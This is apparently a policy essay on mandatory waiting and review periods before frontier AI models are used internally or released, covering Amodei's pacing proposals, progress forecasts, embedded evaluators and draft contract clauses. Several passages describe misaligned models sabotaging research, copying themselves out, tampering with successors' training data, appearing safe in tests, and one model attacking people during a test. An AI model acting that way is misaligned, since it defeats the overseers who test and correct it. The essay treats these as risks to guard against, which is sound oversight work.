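METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains how a powerful AI model can cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal its weights from the developer's servers, or an employee could secretly misuse it. A model with goals its developer did not intend could sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company, even during training. Testing before release is therefore less suited to powerful AI models than to products such as cars and toys, which mainly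 endanger their buyers. METR still considers such testing necessary, because it can prevent harm by malicious customers, but recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

The danger is greatest when a model helps to build its successor. A model with the wrong goals could pass them on, for instance by tampering with the successor's training data. Reviewers would then examine the successor only shortly before its release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the best time to intervene is earlier, before anyone hands AI research over to the first model. By the time a model capable of taking over is ready for release, it may be able to appear safe in tests, and competition will push its developer to release it.

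A test of the final checkpoint also can't show what earlier checkpoints would have done. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even internally. Someone who tested only the much safer final version would have had no reason to ask whether staff had used the snapshot for real work. This is part of Apollo's case for embedded evaluators.

Waiting before internal use keeps an unexamined model away from the company's code and research, but it does not protect against theft. As METR points out, the weights are a risk as soon as they exist unless security is strong. Reviewers also need a well-isolated environment from the first day, because they have to run the model to test it, and Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's tests.

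### The proposals of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. The essay gave few numbers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better AI models.

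Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. For years, Anthropic has used models to write code for filtering data and to speed up the arithmetic on its chips. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

Amodei proposes a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Under other parts of the proposed law, developers would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or deploy it internally, and the government could block either step.

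Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to improve future models' capabilities. It can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic may extend the 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals.

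annawang (2026) proposed a stricter rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, written in a personal capacity three weeks before Amodei's second essay. A developer would file the hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, and could then use it only for safety testing until a set number of calendar days had passed. A legislature would set the number, starting at 10 and possibly raising it to 90. One reason to raise it is that problems in more capable models may take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies work together or a model remembers earlier work.

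| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment | annawang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 |
| Start of the clock | End of training | End of training | Filing of the checkpoint's hash |
| Models covered | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Models that advance the frontier | Families with a checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait |
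| Blocked | Work to improve future frontier models | Research to improve future models | All internal use beyond safety testing |
| Exempt | Other internal work | Other internal work, including safety and security | Safety testing, and further training of the same weights |
| Who can change the wait | A qualified agency, which can lengthen it | Anthropic | The auditor, who can allow early use in an emergency |

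The emergency exception in annawang's rule is narrow. For example, if a model is doing harm and its developer has a newly corrected version that could stop it, the auditor could allow early use of that one named checkpoint, only to respond to that incident. The body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke the permission.

The plans differ mainly in how much of the company's work they cover. Under Anthropic's commitment, staff could give a new model access to customer products or internal servers on the first day, because neither use is research into better models. A model inclined to sabotage or deceive could do harm there too. annawang's rule also covers these uses, but it forbids useful work such as searching for security holes.

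### Time to examine a model

A waiting period can be meant to give people time to examine a model before anyone relies on it, or to slow AI progress. A period that achieves one of these may do nothing for the other. Anthropic could observe its 14 days without anyone testing the model, in which case its research would slow slightly but it would learn nothing about the model. Reviewers could also spend two months on a new model while researchers carried on with one that was almost as good, so progress would hardly slow.

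A waiting period is long enough for examination if reviewers can finish within it. Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days. In the earlier example of a new model generation, reviewers would by then have completed set-up and elicitation and started the full automated runs, but would still be eight days from their preliminary findings. annawang's opening figure of 10 calendar days allows only six to eight working days. Sixty calendar days contain at least 42 working days, enough for the whole review in the example, including ten days to fix a serious fault and test the correction.

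This comparison makes the shorter periods look a little worse than they are, because reviewers who have worked with earlier checkpoints may have their tests and prompts ready when training ends.

If the 10-day waiting period starts when a hash is filed, it could end while the reviewers are still busy with another model. A rule meant to ensure that reviewers examine the model should start the period when they have both the hash and working access, and should require them to finish an agreed set of tests before internal use begins.

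Anthropic's other delay is to pretraining. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had planned to start pretraining its next models in November but postponed this until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The delay gives reviewers no new model to examine, but it is the only one of these measures that helps against theft, since Anthropic can strengthen its security before there is anything new to steal.

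### How much a wait slows progress

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much Amodei's proposal would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human expert. They used the latest model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this model, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in the model, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

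The delay builds up over successive models, so it is longer than a single wait. It is still short because researchers keep working with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

As a simple example separate from Gould and Bostock's model, suppose a new AI model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model do as much as they would have done in 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays their research by 20 days.

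Suppose that superintelligence is six generations away, that each generation takes the same amount of research, and that the first takes 120 days. If every new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as before, the six generations take 328 days without waiting periods.

| Rule | Days to the sixth generation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 328 | – |
| 14-day wait, research continues | 352 | 23 |
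| 60-day wait, research continues | 416 | 87 |
| All research stops for 60 days after each of the first five models | 628 | 300 |

The 60-day wait has a larger proportional effect as progress accelerates. It lengthens the second generation from 80 days to 100, and the sixth from 16 days to 31. This supports Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. However, the wait doesn't stop the acceleration in this example, because each generation is still shorter than the one before.

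Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two weeks and four weeks respectively. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. A law that covered only significantly more capable models would probably cause less delay. The figures are medians of wide ranges. Both analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

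In the September essay, Amodei hoped pacing might provide "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year, so by their estimate, a wait long enough for a thorough review would not meet Amodei's aim. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a much longer lag, under which only models trained at least nine months ago could assist AI research.

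The six-week delay to pretraining has even less effect on pace. Lifland's model gives a slowdown of two to three days, probably a slight underestimate because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company can lose its place in the market through a six-week delay that hardly changes when dangerous capabilities first appear.

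### Waiting periods and caps on computing power

A government that mainly wants slower progress could limit the computing power companies use for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research with two kinds of limit on the models researchers may use. A lag restricts researchers to models that are some months old, or to newer ones no more capable than those. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from assisting with AI research.

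They think caps are as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has longer-term structural benefits. They think the two are close enough in merit that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

A cap might help reviewers indirectly, since new models would arrive less often and the queue would shorten. But a company under a cap could still use each model on the day it finished training. Only a waiting period guarantees time between the end of training and first use, so a cap can't replace it as a safeguard against using an unexamined model.

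### Losing ground to rivals

A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. By Gould and Bostock's figures, 14-day waits throughout the run-up to superintelligence would delay a company by more than a month, which is a large part of a lead of a few months. Sixty-day waits would delay it by about four months and could erase the lead. This is a good reason for Anthropic to ask for a law that also binds its American competitors. It also makes the 14-day experiment a poor guide to how long a wait companies could tolerate if it applied to all of them.

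A domestic law would not bind Chinese developers. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. On that estimate, the United States could keep its lead through the proposed 60-day wait, but not through many more delays of that length.

Critics who want a longer delay draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres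 an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. It matters less to the question of whether someone should examine a model before it starts work. Even a person who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible could accept a few weeks' wait if there were a real chance that the new model would sabotage the research it was meant to speed up.

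### Which work is exempt

An exemption for safety research is reasonable but hard to enforce. Suppose a team uses a new model to write a program that removes false statements from training data. The next model may be both more honest and more capable. Amodei gives data filtering as an example of mundane work, but it could fall inside or outside the exemption. A company could label such a project as safety work in good faith and still be speeding up the development of its next model.

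An exemption for safety testing alone would be easier to check. An auditor could confirm that the checkpoint ran only in the test environment and that nobody used its output elsewhere. But the narrower rule could hinder security work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's own models found a large share of them. Under annawang's rule, Anthropic would have to use an older model for this work until the waiting period ended. That seems acceptable for a few weeks if the older model is nearly as good, but much less so for 90 days if attackers already have something better.

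Developers could also avoid a waiting period by arguing that it doesn't apply to a model. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. It had already concluded in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did not. annawang would compare each model family with the last model that completed its wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new one. annawang would also penalize developers that wrongly claimed an exemption, and would exempt models below a minimum level of capability.

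Wording that starts the waiting period "after training" leaves another gap, because training has no obvious end. A company could use a strong intermediate checkpoint for research while it continued to train the final model. Filing each checkpoint separately avoids disputes about when a model is finished.

### How many checkpoints to file

If submitting a checkpoint delayed training, developers would submit as few as they could, and reviewers would lose the earlier versions that help them understand how a behaviour arose. For example, if a rule stopped training for 10 days after each submission, submitting five checkpoints during a training run would add 50 days, while submitting only the last would add 10.

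This is one reason annawang would block the use of a checkpoint but not further training. The other is that researchers would keep finding better methods during a training pause, so capabilities could jump when training resumed. Because training can continue, an extra filing is little burden on the developer, and filing a checkpoint early lets it complete its wait sooner.

If the waiting period applied before internal use, reviewers might receive more checkpoints than they can handle. A developer that submitted one a week would overwhelm a team that needs 20 working days for each. The team could fully review one representative checkpoint and review only the changes in later ones. It should choose the representative itself, because a developer in a hurry would prefer the checkpoint least likely to raise concerns.

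### If the rules cover only public release

Longer reviews before release could even make internal use more dangerous, by encouraging developers to keep their best models to themselves. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists several measures that delay release without necessarily delaying internal use. For instance, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they deploy a frontier model publicly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Anthropic's commitment would let a model held back in this way work on its successors after the first 14 days.

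In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow even without new rules. Releasing a model requires filters, legal work and training for tasks such as designing slides, which take effort away from AI research. A company that expects to reach superintelligence soon may decide that the extra revenue does not justify that effort. The public and outside researchers would then know less about the most capable models just as those models became most important.

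Patel would require a model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Brinton had proposed a similar rule a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public*, without the 90-day minimum. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards to stop a customer from making a bioweapon has even less reason to trust the model with training the next one. Millions of users would also put the model in situations that no review team had thought of.

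The rule has two weaknesses. First, some models could be safe enough to study inside a secure laboratory but too dangerous to release, for instance if users could get past their refusals about biological weapons. A developer might release one anyway to start the 90 days. Second, public use might not reveal how a model behaves as an AI researcher, especially since Patel would allow the public version to refuse that kind of work. Reviewers would still need to test the model for sabotage in realistic research tasks.

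Internal use can itself provide evidence about a model's alignment, and a ban on all internal use would lose that evidence. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges this but favors first trying models in settings with lower stakes than AI research. After the review, a developer could start with a small group of staff and closely logged tasks, and give the model access to training code last.

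The minimum review period should therefore end before internal use or public release, whichever comes first. In the earlier example, this would keep a new generation out of ordinary use for four weeks, or six if reviewers found a serious fault. If the developer later prepared the same weights for customers, reviewers could examine the new filters and tools in a change review. The developer would therefore gain no time by keeping the model internal.

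## Writing and enforcing the guarantee

A developer that adopts a minimum review period today would do so voluntarily, because the American measures closest to such a requirement set either a maximum time or no time at all. The details therefore depend on what the developer commits to in writing and who can enforce it.

### What binds developers now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

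The 30 days are a maximum. Giving the government one day would satisfy the framework, and a developer that gave none would break no rule. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A full window would contain 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the EU Code's 20 business days, but it would apply only to models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A model dangerous only in biology would fall outside the order. The order also does not stop a developer from training a model further while the government examines it.

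An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks before signing this one. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the administration made few substantive changes apart from shortening the period.

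The government has put more pressure on companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes two cases from June. Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline because of an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. CSET analyst Jessica Ji told the outlet that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned that the order's review windows "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Another law firm, Skadden, advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

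The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the framework treats any particular model.

The government also has testing agreements with individual companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). MeriTalk reports that they build on August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has since renegotiated. Anthropic already had an agreement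 when it gave CAISI one week with Claude Opus 4.5 and another with Opus 4.6, so the agreement secured access but far less than 20 business days.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It reports no review period among the terms. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

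State laws set deadlines for paperwork but no minimum time for testing. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a report at release and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A developer could comply with either law after a one-day review, as long as it described the review honestly.

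### Whether embedded evaluators make a fixed period unnecessary

Some outside reviewers now work inside AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than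 what Altman promised.

The published terms give evaluators time inside the company but do not tie that time to a release. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal deployment under scoped access rules, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The pilot in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks from early December and covers "a handful" of unnamed models, at least one internal-only. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI launches a new model in the fifth week, Transluce's published terms do not require it to wait for Transluce's staff or to show them the version that ships.

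Embedded evaluators can still find things that reviewers would miss in a fixed review period. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents such as one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Reviewers who receive a finished model for four weeks have little chance of learning about these procedures.

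But a launch raises new questions. The last round of training, the final system prompt and the production filters come together only at the end, and the people who understand a company's training records may lack the biology expertise to judge its model's refusals. An assessment with fixed dates can also miss a model. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, so it would have missed a model that finished training on 17 March.

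Embedded evaluators could shorten a review a little by finishing set-up in advance. In the earlier example of a new model generation, set-up takes three of the 20 days before a clean report. The other 17 days would still be necessary, because the expert-led tests, the analysis and the report all need the finished model.

### Drafting the clauses

The clauses below are a template for reviewing a new generation of models. They set a minimum review period of 20 business days and add time when the developer has to fix something. A minor update could use the same wording with 10 business days.

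> **Clause 1.** The developer will not release the model, or use it internally except for testing and further training, until 20 business days have passed and the reviewers have finished the agreed tests. Day 1 is the first business day after the reviewers confirm that they have the frozen release candidate and a helpful-only version, that a trial run on each has worked, and that their staff are free to begin.

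The reviewers' confirmation stops a developer from starting the period with a login that doesn't work. The reference to available staff keeps the period from running out while the model waits in a queue. Reviewers shouldn't be able to stall either, so they would have two business days after receiving access to confirm or to name what is missing. If they did neither, the period would start anyway. If any agreed tests were still unfinished ten business days after the period ended, the developer could release the model but would have to list those tests.

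> **Clause 2.** The clock stops on any business day when a fault makes the candidate unavailable to the reviewers for more than two hours. It also stops when the developer replaces the candidate, and restarts on the business day after a successful trial run on the replacement. At least ten business days must remain when it restarts.

Two hours is an arbitrary limit, but a clear number prevents arguments about whether a slow service counts as a broken one. The clock stops only for faults on the developer's side, not for a reviewer's illness or another client's deadline. The ten days allow for a change review. A change large enough to need a full review would restart the 20 days.

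> **Clause 3.** Only an independent committee of the developer's board may shorten the period, and never to fewer than ten business days. The committee must record its reason, the number of days removed, the tests that reviewers will have to skip and the reviewers' written opinion. A competitor's launch is not a valid reason.

The accord already calls for a board committee that receives reports from internal and external auditors, so its signatories would not need to create a new body. Reviewers should give an opinion but not have the power to agree to a shorter period, because a contracted reviewer that hopes to get access to the next model would find it hard to refuse such a request.

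There can be good reasons to shorten a review, such as when attackers might be exploiting a flaw that the new model could help repair. The committee could then let a few named defenders use the model early while everyone else waited. The reviewers would keep their access and complete the missing days after the release, so a waiver would postpone part of the review instead of cancelling it. Urgent changes to models already in service would follow the separate emergency procedure.

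> **Clause 4.** On the day of release, the developer will publish the dates when access opened and when the clock started, stopped and ended, the hash of every candidate, the record of any waiver, and a list of unfinished tests. The reviewers may publish their own account of these facts without the developer's approval.

The OpenAI pilots set a precedent for the last sentence. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. But OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information from Transluce's report, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Dates and hashes reveal little of commercial value, so the clause should exempt them from redaction. For an internal-only model, the record could go to the board committee and a government institute. OpenAI's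 equivalent committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

Developers have asked for a similar protection themselves. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A company that wants this time can hardly object in principle to giving assessors time to test.

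> **Clause 5.** If the developer releases or uses a model early without a waiver, it will disclose this within two business days, return to the last reviewed version where possible, and give the reviewers the missed days. It will also extend the review period for its next model by twice the number of days missed.

A developer that saved five days would lose ten on its next launch. This penalty removes most of the benefit of cheating, though perhaps not if the developer expects to win a race with its current model. The penalty also does nothing about a model whose weights are already public. For that case, the developer could deposit money with a third party, which would pay it to an independent testing fund after a breach. The reviewers need the right to report a suspected breach directly to the board committee, because otherwise the developer would be the only judge of its own conduct.

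> **Clause 6.** The developer will announce any change to these terms 90 days before it takes effect. No change will apply to a model already under review.

Without this clause, a company could release a model after a week without breaking its promises, by amending them first.

### A release in spring 2027

The table applies these clauses to an invented release. It uses American business days, and there are no federal holidays between the dates shown.

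| Date | Clock | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 1 April | Not started | The developer freezes the candidate, files its hashes and opens access |
| Friday 2 April | Not started | The reviewers complete their trial runs and confirm |
| Monday 5 April | Day 1 | Testing begins |
| Wednesday 7 April | Stopped | The service is down for most of the day |
| Thursday 15 April | Day 8 | The reviewers report that the model answers dangerous biology requests it should refuse |
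| Wednesday 21 April | Day 12 | The developer delivers a corrected candidate in the evening |
| Thursday 22 April | Stopped | The reviewers complete a trial run on the new candidate |
| Friday 23 April | Day 13 | The reviewers begin the change review and continue the remaining tests |
| Tuesday 4 May | Day 20 | The last tests finish |
| Thursday 6 May | Day 22 | The reviewers have filed their report, the developer has answered it in writing, and the period ends |
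| Friday 7 May | – | The developer releases the model and publishes the record |

Without the fault, the review period would have ended on Monday 3 May and the developer could have released the model the next day. The fix delays release by three business days: one for the trial run, and two because only eight of the original 20 days were left when ten were required. If every fix restarted the full period, the earliest release would be Friday 21 May, a further ten business days later.

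The delay depends on how soon the developer responds. A corrected candidate that arrived by day 10 would add one day, while one that arrived on day 18 would add nine. This gives the developer a reason to fix faults quickly and to ask reviewers for findings as they go instead of waiting for a final report. But a developer with a fault on day 18 also has a reason to argue that it is minor, so the reviewers' published account should include their list of unresolved problems.

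Between days 8 and 12 the reviewers still had the old candidate, so the clock kept running. They could use those days for tests that the fix was unlikely to affect, such as hacking challenges. If the developer had withdrawn the faulty candidate on day 8, the clock would have stopped for the four business days it took to prepare a new one.

### How the guarantee fails

A developer can follow most of these clauses and still give its reviewers very little protection. Each likely failure has a sign that someone outside the product team could see.

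| Failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses the launch date before the review starts | An announcement, event invitation or customer briefing dated before day 1 |
| It hands over an early checkpoint to start the clock | A replacement candidate that no finding by the reviewers had prompted |
| It swaps the model late | A released hash that differs from the last reviewed one, or a new candidate with fewer than ten days left |
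| Waivers become routine | Waivers for several releases in a row, with similar reasons |
| The period passes without tests | Access logs with almost no activity, or a report that lists no completed tests |
| The developer calls a new generation a minor update | A ten-day review for a model that the company advertises as a major advance |

OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o before the model's safety tests had begun, which would have counted as the first sign. This would not have proved that the review was worthless, since the team had a fallback version ready and a company may need to book computing capacity months ahead. The warning is stronger when the date is public, because changing it would then cause the company some embarrassment and perhaps lose it some customers.

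The early checkpoint is the hardest of these to distinguish from honest work, because developers improve models until the last moment and a second candidate may be safer. The published record helps because a real fix usually follows a report from the reviewers, and the developer can describe what it changed. If a company always replaces its first candidate in the second week for reasons unrelated to the review, the reviewers should count the review period from the second candidate.

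Access logs also need some interpretation. Reviewers may send the model nothing for several days while they read transcripts. But if they send nothing for the first two weeks of a 20-day period, both the reviewers and the developer should have to explain why, since the reviewers may be at fault.

A long run of trouble-free reviews also deserves scrutiny. If one release in four has a serious fault, as in the earlier queueing example, the chance that 12 releases in a row have none is 0.75¹², or about 3 per cent. The reviewers may be missing faults, or may have learned not to report them. This is at least as likely as the developer having become unusually good at finding faults before the review.

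### Who bears the cost of delay

The developer bears the most obvious cost, because it has already paid for training and can't yet earn anything from the model. If every release waits four weeks, customers are always about four weeks behind, but the lag doesn't grow from one release to the next. The ban on internal use is the exception, because it also slows work on the next model. A company can reduce the cost further if it includes the review in its schedule, as Skadden suggests for the government's window, and prepares its servers, documentation and sales during the same weeks.

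The delay would hurt a small company more than a large one. Four weeks is about 15 per cent of the time left to a start-up with six months of cash, while a company with other products on sale can wait. Secrecy adds to the small company's disadvantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its framework, and that a coalition from both left and right wants the framework published. A public rule limited to frontier models would affect few start-ups, because few can afford to train one.

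Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint about waiting periods in general, since they often compete by releasing quickly. According to 高, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA have argued against early restrictions on models, partly because they expect these to leave the market to a few closed companies. The White House framework exempts open-weight models for now. This is backwards for safety, because the days before release matter more when nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

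Reviewers bear some of the cost. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office space. Refusing payment protects its independence, but a nonprofit cannot provide unpaid reviews for every release by every developer. If reviews became compulsory, someone would have to pay for the staff, including the idle weeks needed to keep reviews from queuing. A levy on developers, collected and distributed by a third party, would protect reviewers' independence better than direct fees.

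When a model helps prevent cyberattacks, giving the order's trusted partners early access is a sensible way to limit the harm of delay, because defenders get the model before the public does. Under Clause 1, that access would still count as a release, so it would need either the full review period or a waiver.

### A promise, an industry agreement or a law

One company can adopt these clauses in a week and fix any bad drafting after the first review reveals it, but it can abandon them just as easily. Altman promised employee-level access in September, and by November OpenAI was announcing narrower pilots. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. A company acting alone, as Anthropic is with its 14-day wait, also falls behind its rivals.

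In California, a large developer could give its promise of a review period some legal force by writing it into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. No law requires the developer to include a review period, but if it fails to follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a modest penalty for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, which takes in more than $1 million an hour. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later, a gap that Clause 6 closes.

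If the main developers adopted the same period together, none would lose ground to the others. They could do this through the accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could agree on common definitions, such as when the period starts, even if they could not agree on its length. But the accord has no penalties, and its six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers. An agreement among competitors to hold back products may also raise antitrust questions, so the developers would want a government's written approval first.

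Google's proposal, as 高 describes it, lies between an industry agreement and a law. An independent body with industry support and federal oversight would verify voluntary safety audits. Such a body could hold the hashes, confirm when the review period began and publish every waiver. Companies would no longer keep their own records, which is the greatest weakness of a company's own promise, but the body could not require them to join.

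Only a law can bind a developer that does not want to wait. The companies disagree about what the law should say. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous deployments, while OpenAI wants a single federal standard that replaces state laws. A law takes years to pass and is hard to correct. Its numbers are also open to bargaining, as the order's were when the administration cut its window from 90 days to 30. The informal pressure of summer 2026 was faster, but companies could not plan for it and the public could not judge it. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria it used to assess models.

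The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the June order, argues for relying on verifiable evidence over faith in institutions. A review period suits that approach because an inspector can check dates and hashes without judging whether a model is safe. A legislature could therefore begin with the parts that are easiest to verify: when the period starts, which model it covers, who may grant a waiver and what the developer must publish. It could set an initial minimum of 20 business days and let an agency raise it if the published records showed that reviewers were finding serious faults in the last few days of the period or after release.
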